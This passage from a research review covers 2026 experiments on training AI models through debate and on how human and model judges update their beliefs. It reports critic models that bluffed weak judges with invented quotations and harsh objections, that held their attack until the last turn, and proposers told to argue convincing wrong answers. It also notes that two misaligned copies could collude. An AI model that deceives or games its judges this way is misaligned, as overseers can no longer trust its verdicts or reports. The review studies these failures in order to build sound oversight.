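Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The baseline became unreliable very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy on the test problems was also lowest for the baseline and highest with both extra turns. Training with the weak judge and both turns produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

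The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, and later speeches had added almost nothing in the prompted debates on code and logic. A reply may become useful only after training, which gives a critic time to learn how to mislead a weak judge. The transcripts support this. Without a rebuttal, the critic trained with the weak judge relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations.

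In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. It did so at first, and once wrote in its solution that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. It soon stopped following the instruction as training continued, with or without a critic, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer given normal instructions. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weak judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge became less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy still rose about as much.

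This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say, because the model had only an instruction that conflicted with its reward, not a lasting tendency to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win. Two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge.

### Why the critiques needed a word limit

These results depended on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour the side that wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. A proposer that loses no matter what it writes gets almost the same reward for right and wrong answers, so it has little to learn from.

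The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to produce a solution that will withstand any objection. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

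The researchers think that without restrictions on the players, a critic that exploits the judge is probably the default result of debate training. But a 150-word limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In a long proof, the critic may need to restate a definition, follow the argument for several steps and show where it fails. A developer who wants to use debate for work that is too hard to judge directly will meet many such errors.

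Training the critic to tell the truth was also difficult. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and rewarded the critic using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when rewarded for doing so, but progress was slow when the reward was for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Elasky and colleagues had suggested that debate needs a critic that classifies answers better than the judge does, but a critic may meet that condition and still be unable to convince a stubborn or inconsistent judge.

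Two methods without a critic did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. In the other, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, which was supposed to make checking easier. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell sharply.

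### Spurious objections on easier problems

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, on the harder questions in MATH, an older set of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four training setups: one with the answer key, one with a single proposer, one with a proposer and a critic, and a four-turn version in which the proposer replied to the critique and the critic had the last word.

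The proposer became more accurate in every case. With debate, its final accuracy was between the single-proposer and answer-key results, as the researchers had hoped. But in the four-turn version, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

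A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. In the invented table above, the judge fooled by the critic accepts 20% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, so being right still raises the proposer's expected reward by 0.16. The judge fooled by the proposer accepts 99% and 92%, so being right raises it by only 0.07. Unfair wins by the critic therefore do less damage than unfair wins by the proposer, provided that the judge still accepts some correct solutions. This may also be one reason why Kenton and colleagues' proposer kept improving when they told its critic to mislead the judge.

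The evidence from Wells and colleagues is preliminary. The comparison used one random seed, and they had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the single-proposer prompts. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debater, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

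Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500. A weaker judge scored the results.

As a stand-in for training, the researchers used best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* items at random, with replacement, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* represents more training. If there are *N* items and rank *k* = *N* is the best, the probability of ending up with the item of rank *k* is

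(*k*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below *k*. With 50 solutions, the chance of selecting the judge's favourite is 2% when *n* = 1, 18% when *n* = 10 and 33% when *n* = 20. The ranking is reversed for the critic, which therefore tends to pick the critique that most lowers the judge's opinion of the solution.

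On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but giving the proposer more room to think did not. On puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

But an ordinary prompted critique was about as useful as one selected to beat the proposer. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. These results raise doubts about whether debate needs an adversary in training, though the experiment had only 28 questions and could easily have missed a small benefit from optimising the critic.

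Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn during training did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard competition maths | Easier competition maths | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
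| Debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, answering in one word |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-*n* selection |
| Length of critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of debate on solutions | More accurate, and stayed so | More accurate with the weak judge | Mostly more accurate |
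| Effect on the judge | Stayed reliable for longer | Rejected more correct solutions | Harder for the proposer to fool |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that raises only real errors can win at most 5% of debates, and has to mislead the judge to win more. On harder problems, more solutions contain errors, so an honest critic can win more often. The model can also increase its reward by getting better at maths rather than by misleading the judge.

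Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critic came to dominate on hard problems when it could write as much as it liked. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several times as much as the longest critique in the DeepMind runs, and it spoke twice in the four-turn version. Their main judge was also weak compared with the debaters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic also won by bluffing. Someone would have to vary difficulty, length and judge separately to find out which matters most.

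Arcadia's disagreement with DeepMind about the critic may come from the difference between selection and training. Best-of-*n* only picks from answers the model already writes to a single question, whereas training can teach the model a trick that works on every question, including new ones. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they compared rewards on training and test problems. The gap between the two was much smaller with a judge than with the answer key, and cutting the training set to a fifth widened it more for the answer key. Ways of persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic may therefore be enough when best-of-*n* selects the proposer's answer, but not when the proposer has had thousands of attempts to learn what the critic misses.

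### Tasks without an answer key

Competition maths let the researchers measure reward hacking, but developers can already train on it with answer keys. Developers would need debate for tasks such as open-ended research, where nobody can mark the result automatically. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one on those tasks.

Maths may also suit debate poorly because the judge had to rule on the final answer, as in the earlier maths debates. Even after accepting the critic's objection to a step, the judge could still have to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict, so pointing to a single step lost much of its benefit. On a task where the reasoning counts, finding the faulty step could be enough.

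Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge. It would miss errors that both judges make, which are more likely if they come from the same model family.

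## Judges who start from a wrong belief, 2026

All the judges in the 2026 training experiments were language models. A judge that keeps its mistakes after hearing them refuted will reward the wrong debater. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recording each judge's answer before and after a debate. They concluded that debate made people more accurate, while its effect on models was mixed and sometimes harmful. But the models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that a debate could overturn.

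### Ten topics and two levels of belief

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific and technological topics that they expected few people to know well, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and exascale computing. Each topic also had a pair of general statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement was that people have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false one was that nobody has done this reliably.

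One pair of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked is more likely to choose the false statement.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair with no hidden text, writing simultaneously for three turns of up to 100 words. Each debater had to argue from the general statement that matched its side, which stopped the two sides from drifting into arguing for the same position in different words. In the supersonic debate, one side described Concorde's commercial flights, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The rule may have made the wrong side easier to beat,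 because that side had to defend a larger falsehood than the question required.

No subject experts checked the statements, and some are less clear-cut than they look. For example, the statement about policy that was labelled false is partly true, because the American government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cut the funding in 1971.

The human judges came from Prolific and agreed not to look anything up. Each person chose between the two general statements, then between the two specific ones, and rated their confidence in the specific answer from 0 to 100. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Each person judged only one question. The researchers kept 507 responses and, where necessary, dropped some at random so that about half of the judges in each condition started with the correct general belief.

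Because the topics were unfamiliar, many of these beliefs were probably weak. Average confidence before the main debates was 58 out of 100, and people's specific answers matched their general beliefs only about 67% of the time.

### Debate and consultancy with human judges

| Condition | People | Correct general belief | Mistaken general belief | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
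| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 50.6% → 58.4% |

In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. This gain is significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Most of it came from people with a mistaken general belief, although their final accuracy was still below 50%.

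In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, more than after debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

The debate group's first answers were right 41.3% of the time, less often than guessing would achieve on average. A group that starts unusually low, partly by bad luck, tends to score closer to the average next time even without help. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain part of the 16-point gain.

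Carro and colleagues had two more groups read debates and answer again before discussing the question with others. Both groups started near 50%, so a low start can't explain their gains. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 324 people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in a thousand experiments. The benefit therefore looks real, but ten points is a better estimate of its size than sixteen.

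Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The final scores were 8.9 points apart, and the researchers report no test of that gap. A standard comparison of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.25. Adding the two extra debate groups widens the gap to 9.9 points, with p ≈ 0.11.

Debate looks stronger when the comparison uses changes in accuracy, with a difference of 18.8 points (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests). But more than half of that difference exists because the consultancy group happened to start ten points higher.

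The debaters in this study had no training in persuading human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories they had not read. Biased presentation, such as needless jargon or padding, moved their verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it, averaged over cases where that side was right and cases where it was wrong.

### A related question and a group vote

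In the transfer test, people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. People were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.14 before correction).

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because this score was almost the same as the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had read about. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so a large loss in transfer is quite possible. The first and final questions also differed, and one may have been easier. Even a clear result would show only modest transfer, because anyone who learns that Concorde carried passengers has the main fact needed for both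 questions.

Human accuracy was highest when votes were combined. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never spoken to each other. A simple majority vote was correct for 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both increases). The weighted vote was correct for two more groups than the simple vote both before and after the debate, so weighting did not increase the gain.

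Voting helps when each judge is right more than half the time and the judges' errors are unrelated. If each is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.586, the accuracy of the 324 people after debate, this gives 63%, almost exactly what the majority vote achieved. When *p* is below 0.5, voting makes the result worse. Groups in which most people held the mistaken general belief were still right only 44% of the time after debate, even with weighted votes. All of these groups reuse answers already counted above, so they are not additional evidence that debate works.

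Talking in a chat room for three to ten minutes didn't make groups of people more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points.

### Models using their own knowledge

Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to eight models, at first without telling them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
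| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Debate significantly raised accuracy only for GPT-5.2 and significantly lowered it only for Gemma. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

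Every model was more accurate before the debate than the people were after it (57.6%), and only Gemma fell below that figure after the debate. The facts were probably in the models' training data. Rahman and colleagues had also found that some model judges beat people on COVID-19 claims after a debate.

The models' high starting accuracy may be enough to explain a fall like Claude's, which was six points. The 92 people in the main debate group corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up 11% of their right ones. If they had started at 85.3%, as Claude did, and switched at the same rates, they would have gained about five points from corrections and lost nine from abandoned right answers, a net loss of four points. With the rates for all 324 people, the net loss would be eight or nine points.

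People who knew enough to start at 85% would presumably be harder to mislead, so this doesn't predict what they would do. But it does show that accuracy can rise for people and fall for Claude even when both respond to debate in similar ways. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and gave up only two of its 168 right ones, both better rates than people's.

Gemma's collapse has more to do with the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. It chose the first side about 70% of the time, whether or not that side was right. Llama had a similar problem, scoring 83.3% in one order and 42.4% in the other. Showing each debate in both orders doesn't restore the knowledge these models used when they answered alone.

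The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large, an idea with some support in the 2024 results. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in capability, and the small models were too weak to follow them. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation easily, because it is more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 but still gained from debate.

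### Telling a model what to believe

Because the models knew so much, the researchers had to create mistaken judges. They mainly did this by telling the judge that it held either the true or the false general belief and should respond "authentically from this perspective". They told it to base its verdict on that belief and the debate, and to ignore its general knowledge. It could revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

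| Judge and protocol | Told the true belief | Told the false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 51.5% → 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
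| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

Debate raised GPT-5.2's average by only one point because accuracy rose by 13 points among judges told the true belief and fell by 11 among those told the false one. Claude's average after consultancy also combines two large changes, but there accuracy fell among judges told the true belief and rose among those told the false one. The judge followed the consultant often enough to pull both groups towards 50%.

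GPT-5.2 benefited most from debate when it used its own knowledge, but debate made it less accurate when it was given a false belief, probably because the debate made the instruction easier to follow. Before the debate, a judge told that supersonic aircraft never worked had to work out which statement about American policy fitted that belief. During the debate, one side argued explicitly from the same belief, so the judge could see which answer it was supposed to prefer. GPT-5.2's answers matched the belief it had been given about 85% of the time before the debate and 97% afterwards. If this explanation is right, accuracy fell because GPT-5.2 followed the instruction more closely, and the result is little evidence about whether debate can correct an error.

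GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did correct some of the false beliefs, and their average gains were significant. They may have given more weight to the instruction that allowed them to revise their beliefs. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have seemed contradictory and that some results may reflect how models handled the conflict.

The researchers also tried changing the internal states of the three small models. They compared a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) when it answered as a particular character with those from its ordinary answers. The characters included a physicist, for the true beliefs, and someone afraid of flying, for the false ones. The difference gave a direction *v* for each character. They then adjusted the activations *h* by the rule

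*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0).

If *h* extends less than a threshold *τ* in the direction *v*, the rule moves it up to *τ*. Otherwise it leaves *h* unchanged.

With this method alone, the models' answers before the debate matched the intended belief only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the plain instruction and 79% when the researchers combined both with a demographic description. Debate didn't significantly improve the average accuracy of any small model under any of these methods. The accuracy of Qwen with the plain false instruction fell from 44.7% to 13.5%.

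### Panels of model judges

Voting helped the models less than it had helped people. One test used three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, some told the true belief and others the false one. Their weighted votes were right 52.5% of the time before the debate and 55.3% after it, which is not a significant change. Seven judges were no better than three. Copies of one model with the same instruction tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more votes helps little.

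Requiring three copies to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). But the researchers counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could explain much of the loss.

Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). These judges also had different demographic descriptions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of mixing models from any effect of the descriptions.

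In panels of identical models, judges who started with the correct answer gave in to a wrong majority more often than judges who started with the wrong answer gave in to a correct one. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive in these discussions. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference wasn't significant after correction in the three-judge panels they tested.

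### Instructed beliefs and held beliefs

The people in this experiment had their own beliefs, usually without much confidence, and nobody asked them to defend those beliefs, whereas the models had an explicit instruction. Before the debate, people with the correct general belief were 42 points more accurate than people with the mistaken one, compared with a gap of 78 points for Claude. The artificial beliefs therefore influenced the models' answers much more than people's own beliefs influenced theirs.

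A belief given in a prompt may also differ in kind from one the model actually holds. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a false fact in its prompt and asked simple questions about it. The model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in only 9% of responses. When they decoded the model's internal activations as it processed an answer that treated the fact as true, they found words such as "false" and "wrong". After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, the model used new ones as if they were its own knowledge in 86% of responses. They used a small model and didn't study debate, but their results suggest that a model can follow a stated belief while representing it as false.

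Describing a person to a model doesn't reliably make it respond like that person. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 people with models given each person's characteristics and starting opinion. After reading the same online comments, the models changed their stated opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. Demographic and personality details didn't consistently make the imitation more accurate. Without the person's real starting opinion, the models couldn't reliably predict the final one.

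A fairer comparison between people and models would use questions that each judge gets wrong without being told what to believe. Researchers could also give a model false beliefs by training it on documents before the debate. Either way, the people and models would need similar starting accuracy, so that a difference in their gains in accuracy would reflect how they respond to the arguments.
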